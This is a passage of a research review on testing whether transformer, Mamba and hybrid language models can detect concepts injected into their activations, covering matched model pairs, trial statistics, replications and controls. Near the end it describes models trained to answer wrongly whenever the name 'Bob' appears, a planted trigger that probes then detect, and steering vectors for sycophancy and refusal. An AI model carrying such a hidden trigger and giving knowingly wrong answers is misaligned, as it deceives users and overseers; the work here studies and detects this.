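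Olmo Hybrid differs from Olmo 3 7B in more than its recurrent layers. It was trained on the improved data mix from Olmo 3 32B, although an early trial with the 7B mix showed similar trends. Its learning rate followed a different schedule, and its batches were twice as large in mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. To keep the parameter counts close, Ai2 cut the number of heads from 32 to 30, which narrowed the residual stream from 4,096 numbers to 3,840. Researchers already can't inject the same vector into both models, because each model represents concepts differently, and they also have to scale the injection to each stream. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)* gives 5.50 trillion tokens of pretraining for the hybrid and 5.93 trillion for Olmo 3.

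The released Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 were also adapted to long texts in different ways, which complicates the comparison that would reveal a memory limit. Merrill and colleagues removed the information about token position from the hybrid's attention layers, while Olmo 3 kept a version of it. On the RULER test at 64,000 tokens, the hybrid led Olmo 3 by 6 points when both used the Olmo 3 method, but the released hybrid leads by 14. More than half of that gap therefore comes from the different extension methods. A similar gap in the accuracy of the models' reports about earlier states would be just as hard to attribute to architecture.

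Post-trained versions should be compared at the same stage of training. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed both Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, released the hybrid as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example answers, and after direct preference optimization (DPO), in which it learns to favor the better of two answers. The final Olmo 3 Instruct also went through reinforcement learning, so the hybrid's DPO version should be compared with Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint instead. The training of these two versions still differs slightly. Before the instruction stages, both models trained on long worked solutions, but the hybrid's set was about five percent larger because it included extra examples of calling software tools. The data for the instruction and preference stages were identical.

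The same lessons did not have the same effect, however:

| Benchmark | Olmo 3, SFT | Hybrid, SFT | Olmo 3, DPO | Hybrid, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| BigBench Hard (reasoning) | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AlpacaEval (quality of chat replies) | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

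Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are fairly close after SFT. After DPO, Olmo 3 is 12 points ahead in reasoning and Olmo Hybrid is 13 points ahead in chat. A difference in self-reports that first appears after DPO might reflect either of these changes, so the base, SFT and DPO versions of both models are worth testing. Even the base versions were trained on some dialogue-like material, because the mid-training mix for Olmo Hybrid was 6 percent instruction data and 8 percent examples of step-by-step thinking.

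Software can also cause errors. After post-training, the hybrid scored much lower unless Merrill and colleagues switched off two speed optimizations in the program that ran it. They suspect that small rounding errors built up as the recurrent layers updated their states, because storing those states more precisely brought the scores back to a similar level. Experimenters who deliberately alter the states would first have to rule out such accidental changes.

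Waleffe and colleagues matched training more strictly for Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter models. They trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on the same 3.5 trillion tokens, with the same vocabulary and training settings. The models are within about five percent of each other in size. This is the only set at this scale that includes a pure state-space model. Of the hybrid's 56 layers, only four are attention layers, while 24 are Mamba-2 and 28 are feed-forward.

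The models still differ in more than how they carry information between tokens. Only the transformer marks token positions explicitly, and its feed-forward layers use a different nonlinear function from the hybrid's. None of the three has gone through post-training, so they suit sentence-completion tests better than tests that ask a question. It is unclear whether the transformer is available, because Waleffe and colleagues announced the release of only the Mamba-2 model and the hybrid, whereas the model card, Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, also refers to a "released" transformer. ib-ssm's *mamba2-8b-3t-4k-hf* converts the Mamba-2 model for the widely used Transformers software library, which makes its activations easier to read and change.

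Nvidia later trained a closer match for a hybrid, using exactly the same 15 trillion tokens for the transformer Nemotron-T-8B as for the hybrid Nemotron-H-8B, according to *Nemotron-H*. The hybrid and the transformer have close scores on many tasks, such as 72.8 and 73.2 on MMLU. But Nvidia lists only the hybrid among its released models, and only the hybrid has an instruction-tuned version.

IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro is a transformer, and Granite 4.0 H-Micro is a hybrid. Both are available as instruction-tuned models with open weights, so a researcher can ask them about injected thoughts or their own confidence without training them further. IBM says the Granite 4.0 family shares a corpus and a post-training recipe. But the two models may not have seen the same documents in the same amounts, and, as with Olmo, a shared recipe may not produce equal skills.

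*Revenge of the Fallen?* (Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares three model families trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text: Pythia (transformers), Mamba, and RWKV-4, a recurrent design that gives older tokens less weight. At the largest size used, Pythia and Mamba differ by 0.25 percent in parameters. The smallest models are less closely matched, as Mamba 130M has 20 percent fewer parameters than Pythia 160M. Separate groups trained the families, so training settings other than the data may differ.

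The Pile families come in a range of sizes. Michaelov and colleagues compared five Pythia models, five Mamba models and four RWKV-4 models to find out which architecture best predicts human responses to words, such as a brain signal that varies with how expected a word is. They compared the models by size and by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The same approach would work for introspection. Plotting introspective accuracy against perplexity would show whether Mamba models fall on the same curve as transformers. The obstacle is the capability floor, because these are small base models that have never learned to answer questions as an assistant.

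In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) started from an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a 16-layer transformer. They turned its four middle layers into a block that can run repeatedly, with seven layers before it and five after. They then trained this model and an unchanged copy on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order. This is the only pair in the table with shared starting parameters, and sharing them removes much of the luck of training from scratch. However, the looped model has one small extra component, which feeds the output of the first seven layers back in at every loop.

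Chen and colleagues later trained the looped block on answers the model had produced with more loops. The control did not receive this training, so versions of the model from before that step are the better match for it.

The most tightly controlled models are the small Olmo-style ones that Merrill and colleagues trained to choose the design of Olmo Hybrid. At seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model, a pure Mamba-2 model and several hybrids on identical data with identical optimizer settings. Parameter counts still vary somewhat within each size. Their list of released Olmo Hybrid models includes the 7B versions but not these smaller ones, though the training code is public.

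### Equal on paper

Models that are equally good at predicting text can still differ in particular skills. Olmo Hybrid needed 35 percent fewer tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same prediction error on web text, but 49 percent fewer to reach the same MMLU score. If Olmo 3 is trained on 6 trillion tokens, Olmo Hybrid would match its prediction error after about 3.9 trillion tokens and its MMLU score after about 3.1 trillion. Ai2 has released intermediate checkpoints, so a researcher could compare Olmo 3 with a checkpoint from either point, but no single checkpoint matches it on both measures.

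The Nvidia models show a larger mismatch. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 64.2 on six standard tasks, slightly above the transformer's 62.4. But it failed to find a given person's number in phonebooks longer than about 1,000 tokens, while the transformer remained almost perfect up to 4,000. A model needs this kind of recall to report an earlier state, and the average scores do not reveal the difference.

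The models also made different kinds of errors. Waleffe and colleagues found that the state-space models often produced a wrong number with several correct digits in the right places, which they call "fuzzy memory". If memory for internal states is similarly fuzzy, a state-space model might answer "mountain" when the injected concept was "volcano". A grader who accepts only exact matches would then penalize it more than a transformer that either retrieves the concept or misses it completely. Scoring near misses separately would show whether this happens.

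Looped models with the same number of parameters can use different amounts of computation. If the four-layer block runs $r$ times, a token passes through $7 + 4r + 5$ layers. The accuracy figures are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and come from the version that Chen and colleagues trained for an average of four loops.

| Model | Layers applied per token | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
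| Control without loops | 16 | 44.1 |
| Looped model, one loop | 16 | 40.9 |
| Looped model, four loops | 28 | 56.2 |

With one loop, the two models use nearly the same computation per token, but the looped model is slightly weaker. With four loops, it is clearly stronger but uses 75 percent more layers. Its training also took more computation, because it often ran several loops on the same tokens. If the looped model reported its states more accurately only at four loops, its greater skill could explain the result. An advantage at one loop as well would be more interesting, because there the looped model is weaker at mathematics and has no extra layers.

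### Trials and training runs

Even with a well-matched pair, a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Suppose one model truly detects 20 percent of injected concepts and the other 30 percent. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of finding the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5 percent risk of announcing one when none exists. The approximate number of trials she needs for each model is

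$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two detection rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, this gives $7.84 \times 0.37 / 0.01$, or about 290 trials per model. To tell 20 percent from 25 percent, she would need about 1,090. Trials without an injection come on top of these, because a model that says "yes" more often will detect more concepts without being any more accurate.

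The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Some concepts are easier to detect than others, so ten trials with "volcano" give her less information than one trial with each of ten concepts. If she runs $m$ trials per concept and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of about $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten trials per concept and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and 290 trials become about 810. She can offset some of this increase by testing both models on the same concepts and comparing the results concept by concept. If the models always choose the most probable token, repeating an identical trial adds no information, since the answer will be the same.

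More trials make her more certain about these two models, but not about their architectures. Two transformers that differ only in their random starting values can turn out quite differently, as Jiang's small transformers did. Suppose that the true gap between matched models varies from pair to pair with variance $\tau^2$, and that the sampling error in each pair's gap has variance $\sigma^2/n$ after $n$ trials per model. The average gap over $k$ pairs then has variance

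$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first does not change. With one pair of models, $k$ is 1 no matter how many concepts the researcher injects. For example, if detection rates vary between training runs of the same design with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Two models of the same architecture would then differ by 10 points or more about one time in six.

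Researchers are unlikely to train a 7-billion-parameter model ten times to measure this variation. Several pairs from different laboratories can partly substitute for repeated runs if the gap has the same direction in the Olmo, Granite and Pile families. Repeated runs are practical for models with a few hundred million parameters, but these are also the most likely to fall below the capability floor. Researchers would probably have to train them to report their states directly, using the same examples for every architecture, then test them on concepts not in those examples.

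## What has concept injection shown in transformers, and how far can it be trusted?

In the year since Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced concept injection, other groups have repeated it on many open transformers, traced part of the mechanism behind the successes, and found several ways for a model to pass the test without monitoring its own states. The same doubts apply to running the test on Mamba or a hybrid.

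### How a trial works

Lindsey first needed a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. He prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the word, recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average of the same recording for other words:

$$v_c = h(c) - \overline{h}$$

Here $h(c)$ is the recording for concept $c$ and $\overline{h}$ is the average for the others. The subtraction removes what all such prompts share, such as the fact that someone wants information, and leaves mostly what is particular to the word. During a trial, he added the vector at the layer it came from:

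$$h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at that layer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. The addition begins just before the question and continues through every token of the reply. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the network, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about.

A second language model grades the reply. A trial succeeds only if the reply is coherent and the model says it detects an injected concept, names the right one, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition enforces internality, because it stops the model from inferring the concept from its own words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Lindsey, splits the outcome into four scores.

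| Score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Injected trials in which the model claims to notice something |
| False positive rate | Untouched trials in which it makes the same claim |
| Introspection rate | Injected trials in which it claims detection and names the right concept |
| Forced identification rate | Injected trials in which it names the right concept after the researchers begin its reply with a claim of detection |

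Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of injected trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way up the network. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect anything, though the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The 20 percent figure was the highest across the layers and strengths tested, so the rate for new concepts would probably be slightly lower.

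The model often failed to notice weak injections, and strong ones dominated its reply. When "vegetables" was injected too strongly, the model only remarked that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In another trial it denied detecting a thought about the ocean, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had clearly affected the output, but Lindsey counts such a reply as a failure.

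Opus 4.1 also detected random vectors, which don't represent any particular concept, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in just 9 of 100 trials. It detected concept vectors with their signs reversed about as well as ordinary ones, and the words it named in response had no visible pattern.

### Where the ability comes from

Base models fail the test because they claim to detect an injected thought about as often without an injection as with one. Macar and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B, an open transformer from Google, claimed detection in 42.3 percent of trials without an injection and roughly 40 percent of trials with one.

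To find the training stage at which the model begins to distinguish the two kinds of trial, they tested successive checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, a larger relative of Olmo 3 7B. The model still made more false claims than true ones after SFT, but true claims outnumbered false ones after DPO, the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then ran their own short training experiments from the SFT checkpoint.

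| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false positive rate (points) | Introspection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Released SFT checkpoint | −11.5 | 1.7 |
| Released DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5 |
| SFT, then short DPO training | +14.4 | 7.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on shuffled pairs | +0.6 | 3.6 |
| SFT, then DPO on reversed pairs | −21.8 | 1.0 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6 |

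Training on the better answers alone did not help, so the improvement seems to come from the contrast between better and worse answers. The subject of the answers mattered little, since any one domain in the data was enough to produce some discrimination and none was necessary. If Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid follow the same pattern, detection should first appear in their DPO versions, which is also where their other skills diverge.

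Post-training can produce detection, but it can also hide it, because it teaches many models to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that drives refusals from Gemma's activations. At strength 2, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the introspection rate from 4.6 to 24.1 percent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

It is hard to tell from these rates whether Gemma became more sensitive or only more willing to say "yes". *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a project to measure such reports in open models, borrows a score from signal detection theory that separates the two:

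$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and a model that can't tell the trials apart scores 0. Gemma without its refusal direction scores about 1.8. The original Gemma's score depends on its true false positive rate, which a finite number of clean trials can only estimate. If that rate were one in a thousand, the original would score about 1.9, and removing the direction would have changed only its willingness to report an injection. A transformer and a state-space model could also differ only in that willingness.

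In Gemma, detection depends mainly on the feed-forward networks. When the vector was injected at layer 37 of 62, removing whole attention layers hardly changed the detection rate. Replacing the layer 45 feed-forward network's output with its average from runs without injection cut the rate from 39.0 to 24.2 percent.

Macar and colleagues then broke the feed-forward layers down into features. Some of these, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. Earlier layers contain many weaker features, called evidence carriers, which each respond to particular kinds of disturbance. An injected vector activates some of the carriers, which suppress the gates and make the model less likely to answer "No". When the researchers reset 200 gates to their values from runs without injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The strongest gate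 hardly behaves this way in the base model, which suggests that post-training builds the circuit.

An injection above the gates cannot reach them at the same token, which fits the finding that detection peaks for injections in the middle layers while forced identification keeps rising toward the late ones. The circuit's location in the feed-forward layers also suggests that a network could lose its attention layers and still detect injections. Hybrids usually keep separate feed-forward layers, but pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models fold that function into their recurrent blocks, so the circuit would have to form somewhere else.

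### Asking about an earlier turn

Lindsey's vector is still active while the model answers. But in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They had written that exchange in advance, so its wording could not reveal the injection. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The only remaining trace was in the key-value cache (in a state-space model, it would be in the recurrent state).

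When the model was asked only whether a concept had been injected, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt also included an explanation of how a transformer can access its earlier states and the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probability was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

The signal was present even when the model answered "no", so an experimenter who reads only the answers would miss it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. In injected trials, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent around layer 60 of 64, and then the last two or three layers lowered it.

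The explanation may improve accuracy for reasons that have little to do with its content. Filler text of the same length, followed by a vaguely worded question, led to even higher accuracy, averaging 84 percent over trials with and without an injection. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanation lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, which is worse than guessing.

### Noticing without knowing what

Large models can also detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open transformers. The ranges below cover results across injection layers and include only coherent replies.

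| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (%) | 3.6 to 53.9 | 4.3 to 31.7 |
| Detected and named correctly (%) | 1.3 to 13.9 | 0.7 to 12.9 |
| False positives | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" (%) | 74.8 | 21.3 |

These models mostly guessed common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept was injected. A model with partial access to an injected "volcano" should instead guess related words such as "mountain" or "lava". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without access to its content, and that they name the right concept only when the injection itself makes the word more likely. A state-space model that produced near misses such as "mountain" would differ from these transformers.

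Two further experiments support the split between detection and identification. In the first, the researchers replaced the model's opening "Ok." in the prompt with the concept word, such as "Bread." At one layer this raised Qwen's correct identifications from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while detection never gained more than 11.4 points at any layer. In the second, they stopped injecting when the reply began, and identification dropped sharply but detection did not.

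Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report contrary evidence. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected into the earlier turn. With the best prompt, its late layers favored the right answer in 99.9 percent of trials when the concept was "programming" and 89 percent when it was "death", but never when it was "cats" or "bread". The vector was no longer active when the model was asked, so it could not have been boosting the word directly. Lederman and Mahowald respond that the earlier injection could still have raised the word's probability without the model recognizing anything.

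*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) uses a baseline to help settle this. In six models that handle both images and text, it compares how often each model names the injected concept when asked about its thoughts with how often the concept surfaces under injection alone. Among the models that could follow the baseline prompt, only Gemma 3 27B named the concept more often when asked. It also raised only 3 false alarms in 972 trials without injection. Correct names from the other models are therefore weak evidence of introspection, and the case for it in those models depends on whether they can detect an injection.

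Even the replication of the basic finding is disputed. Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama 3.1 405B detected injected concepts, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result for the same model under Lindsey's strict criterion. Lederman and Mahowald searched injection strengths up to 11 and excluded incoherent replies from their rates, which may explain part of the disagreement.

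### A general push toward "yes"

Injecting a large vector might disturb a network so much that it outputs "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was "no", and the rate of "yes" answers did not rise. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 points on plain factual questions.

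*Introspection or entropy?*, a replication on 14 open models, challenges this kind of control. A model's choice between two answers depends on the difference $d$ between their scores before the conversion to probabilities:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose an injection raises $d$ by 4. On a question where the model starts out certain of "no", with $d = -10$, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.005 to 0.25 percent, which is too small a change to notice in the model's answers. On a question about injected thoughts, where the model might start at $d = -2$, the same increase raises the probability of "yes" from 12 to 88 percent. Counting "yes" answers would therefore make the effect look specific to introspection.

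Injection shifted $d$ itself by about the same amount, on average, on the detection question and the factual questions. The mean difference between the two shifts was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero, but individual models ranged from −2.83 to +4.14, so the average hides large effects in both directions. On questions whose right answer was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, $d$ tended to fall. The injections seem to make models less sure of any answer, which looks like a push toward "yes" only when they began with a firm "no".

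The same replication also included a question that named a concept. None of the 14 models was significantly more inclined to say "yes" when the named concept was the injected one than when it was a very different one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found an even closer match between shifts on the detection question and shifts on factual questions in small models, with a correlation of 0.999.

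Some results count against this explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected random noise of the same length as their concept vectors, and it barely moved the model toward "yes", so disturbance alone is not enough. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. In 23.3 percent of the pairs, both directions triggered detection, which could not happen if a single direction in the network stood for "yes". A loss of confidence could still produce this result, because many of the gates respond to text that leads into negative answers generally, and suppressing them might weaken other kinds of "no" as well.

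A better test asks a question that can't be answered "yes" or "no". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence had the stronger injected thought. The model did much better than chance when the concept was injected in the first few layers, and larger differences in strength made the task easier. It failed when the concept was injected in late layers. The ability is narrow, but a bias toward "yes" can't explain it.

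The most demanding controls use questions that closely resemble the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3 235B whether another model had received an injected thought. At many layers, it answered "yes" as often as it did about itself. They then focused on layers where it answered "yes" less often about the other model. At one of these layers, it still reported feeling as though it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The evidence for introspection is that it reported an injected thought of its own more often than it gave either of these answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that answers to questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, they shifted more than answers to the introspection question did.

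### Tampering or a strange prompt?

In Lindsey's experiment, the only unusual trials are those in which the model's activations were altered, so a model that detects anything unusual would score the same as one that monitors its own activations. Singh and colleagues distinguished the two by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone and filled the prompt with instructions to be obsessed with the concept.

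When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injected" or "not injected", it never claimed an injection in untouched trials, but it did in 10.9 percent of injected trials and 48.5 percent of trials with an obsessive prompt. Other models had a third option, prompt manipulation. The rows below show the percentage of each answer Llama 3.1 70B gave under one of two wordings.

| What the researchers did | Answer: nothing | Answer: injection | Answer: prompt manipulation |
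|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama clearly responded to the injections, since it answered "nothing" much less often. But it did not identify the kind of interference, and its answers were split almost evenly between the two kinds. None of the models that passed the two-option test could reliably distinguish the three kinds of trial.

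Singh and colleagues concede that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from, so failure here does not prove that introspection is absent. The depth of the injection may also matter. For each model they reported the setting that gave the most accurate detection, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early is similar to a change in the input, so the model has little basis for distinguishing the two. Claude did best with injections at much later layers. Lindsey also found that Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, so they distinguished the text from the injection to some degree. Outsiders cannot run the three-way test on those models because they have no access to the activations.

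A state can also shape a model's behavior without showing up in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain. The state changed the model's behavior, a probe could read it at the point where the answer formed, and the model could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, no way of asking drew out more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

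The broadest replication, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), was published on December 4, 2026. It repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the pattern other explanations could cover. It also examined how accurate answers relate to chatbots' common tendency to deny having mental states because they are AI. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that such complications generally undermine the case for introspection. Only the companies that own the strongest candidates for introspection can test them directly. Since open models can produce similar results for other reasons, Shiller puts the burden on those companies to show that their models are different. This complicates a comparison of architectures, because the evidence is weakest in models with public weights.

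### The Jacobian lens

Comparisons also depend on the quality of the vectors. The difference between two recordings may capture a concept well in one network and poorly in another, and the second network would then seem worse at introspection. The Jacobian lens offers a recipe based on how a network carries information forward. Gurnee and colleagues use it both to find concepts that a model is in a position to report and to inject them. Its central object is a matrix:

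$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_{\text{source}}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\text{source}}$ is the residual stream at one layer and $h_{\text{target}}$ is the stream at a later one. Each entry of the matrix measures how much one number in the later stream changes when one number in the earlier stream changes slightly. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many texts, so $J$ describes what the layers in between usually do.

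A researcher can find out which words a state is likely to lead to by multiplying the state by $J$ and applying the model's final step. The logit lens skips the multiplication, which assumes that later layers leave the state unchanged. Suppose a layer represents "volcano" along its first dimension, but the final step reads the word from the second. The logit lens misses the word, but if later layers usually copy 80 percent of the first dimension into the second, $J$ contains the entry 0.8 and multiplying by it reveals the word.

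The matrix also works in the other direction. If $u_w$ is the vector that the final step uses to score the word $w$, then

$$v_w = J^\top u_w$$

is the direction in the earlier layer that raises the word's score fastest on average. Adding $v_w$ to the stream injects a concept that the network tends to turn into speech. Any network that allows the calculation of gradients has such a matrix, so a researcher can build vectors for a transformer and a state-space model by the same rule.

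A vector designed to promote "volcano" will do so whether or not the model notices anything, so a correct name is less informative. The lens is also a poor guide to detection. Macar and colleagues found that the strongest gate turns off when they push the residual stream in either direction along a concept vector. The lens relies on averaged derivatives, which describe linear effects, and a response that drops on both sides of its starting point can have an average slope of zero.

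### Controls for comparing architectures

A researcher who brings the test to a new architecture needs most of the following, with the same number of trials and the same search for good settings in every model:

- Enough untouched trials. Three hundred without a false positive put the true rate below about 1 percent, whereas 30 leave room for almost 10.
- Random vectors as long as the concept vectors, scaled to each network's residual stream.
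- Unrelated questions on which the model leans toward "no" about as strongly as it does on the detection question, and others to which the answer is "yes". The shift in $d$ is a fairer measure than the number of answers.
- A question with no "yes" or "no" in it, such as which of two sentences carries the stronger injection.
- The detection question asked about another model.
- Prompts that push the concept without any injection.
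- The same injection without a question about thoughts, to show how often the concept surfaces anyway.
- Trials in which the injection ends before the question begins. These are the ones that put a cache and a recurrent state to the test.
- Separate concepts for choosing the layer, strength and wording. *Did I See It or Think It?* used 50 for the choice and 150 for the score.
- A version of each model trained to report injections, which shows that the setup can register success. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* includes one that reached a $d'$ of 5.15 on vectors it had not trained on, equivalent to detecting 99.5 percent of injections with 0.5 percent false positives. If a trained Mamba model scored near zero in the same setup, a zero from the untrained one would say little about its architecture.

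## Can Mamba and hybrid models name concepts injected into them?

To run the volcano test on Mamba, a researcher can add the vector to the residual stream, as in a transformer, or to the recurrent state, which has no direct counterpart in a transformer. In what appears to be the only test of this kind so far, two models often named concepts injected into the recurrent state but rarely or never named those injected into the residual stream.

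Later layers process a vector added to the residual stream as they do the model's own representations, and the gate in each recurrent layer controls how much of it enters the state. A vector added directly to the state skips the gate. It then affects both the layer's output at the current token and the state carried to the next one. The closest equivalent in a transformer would be an edit to the key-value cache.

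### How a state injection fades or builds up

Suppose the researcher adds a vector $v$ to one layer's state at token $t$ and then stops. Because the update is linear, later text does not change the addition except through the gates. After $k$ more tokens, what remains is

$$A_{t+k} \cdots A_{t+2}\, A_{t+1}\, v$$

In Mamba-2, $A$ is a single number per head, so the vector shrinks but keeps its direction within that head. Adding $v$ at every token instead means that what remains of each addition accumulates. If a constant share $a$ remains at each token, $n$ additions sum to $(1-a^n)/(1-a)$ times $v$. The table gives the size of the addition in multiples of $v$.

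| Injection | Head keeps 0.9 per token | Head keeps 0.99 per token |
|---|---|---|
| One dose, 20 tokens later | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| A dose at each of 20 tokens, at the last dose | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| The same 20 doses, 50 tokens after the last | 0.05 | 11.0 |

An attention head that reads twenty tokens carrying the same vector returns a weighted average of them, which is no larger than one copy, so the vector does not accumulate as it can in a recurrent state. Adding the same vector at every token of the question can therefore disturb a recurrent state far more than a transformer.

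In Mamba-1, each number in the state has its own decay rate, so an injected vector changes direction as it shrinks. If $v$ is $(1, 1)$ and the two numbers keep 0.99 and 0.5 of their value per token, ten tokens later it is about $(0.90, 0.001)$. A vector that stood for "volcano" when the researcher injected it may by then stand for something else. Mamba-3 also rotates its state from token to token, so the researcher has to account for that rotation when building the vector.

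Raw size is a poor guide to strength even among transformers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a strength of 20 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 10 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Mamba may also be more fragile. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* describes an experiment that disturbed parts of Mamba-130M and GPT-2 related to factual knowledge. Perplexity on nine kinds of fact rose by 46 to 475 percent in Mamba, while in GPT-2 it changed by anywhere from a 45 percent fall to a 22 percent rise. However, the method classed 668 of Mamba's 768 candidate directions as sensitive, so the disturbance may have been broader in Mamba.

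It is safer to match injections by their effect. The researcher could tune the strength for each model and site until the injection raises the probability of the concept word by the same amount in ordinary text that doesn't ask about thoughts. If one model still named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts, the extra successes could not come from a stronger push toward the word.

### Steering and probing outside transformers

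In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) gave the first evidence that such vectors work in recurrent language models. They paired Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text collection, and gave both the same chat training. Their other pair, RWKV-v5 7B and Llama 2 7B, is less closely matched because the two models had different training.

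They built their vectors from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors, such as sycophancy and refusal. For each question, one version of the prompt ended with the letter of the answer that showed the behavior, and the other with the opposite letter. The vector was the difference between the average activations at that letter. They applied the same formula to the recurrent state:

$$v_{\text{state}} = \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{behavior}] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{opposite}]$$

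where $s$ is the state of one layer.

Adding vectors to the residual stream worked in all four models, and best in the middle layers. It changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 but more consistently, since stronger steering did not always have a stronger effect in Llama 2. The smaller effects in recurrent models may be partly due to the lettered answer format, which Waleffe and colleagues later found Mamba models had trouble with.

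Steering the state also worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the residual stream and the state together usually changed behavior slightly more than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that a vector added to the stream already alters the state, so steering the state as well adds little.

In their most relevant demonstration, they built a state vector from the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English", and added it to RWKV once, at the last token before its reply to a request for a story about dogs. The whole story came out in French. This shows that a single change to the state can affect the text that follows, but it does not show that the vector lasted, because the first French words could have led the model to continue in French.

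Probes also transferred to Mamba. The conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), trained Mamba and BTLM to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. It then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". One standard linear probe recovered the right answers with an AUROC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. A detector of unusual activations scored slightly higher in BTLM (0.81 to 0.85) than in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82).

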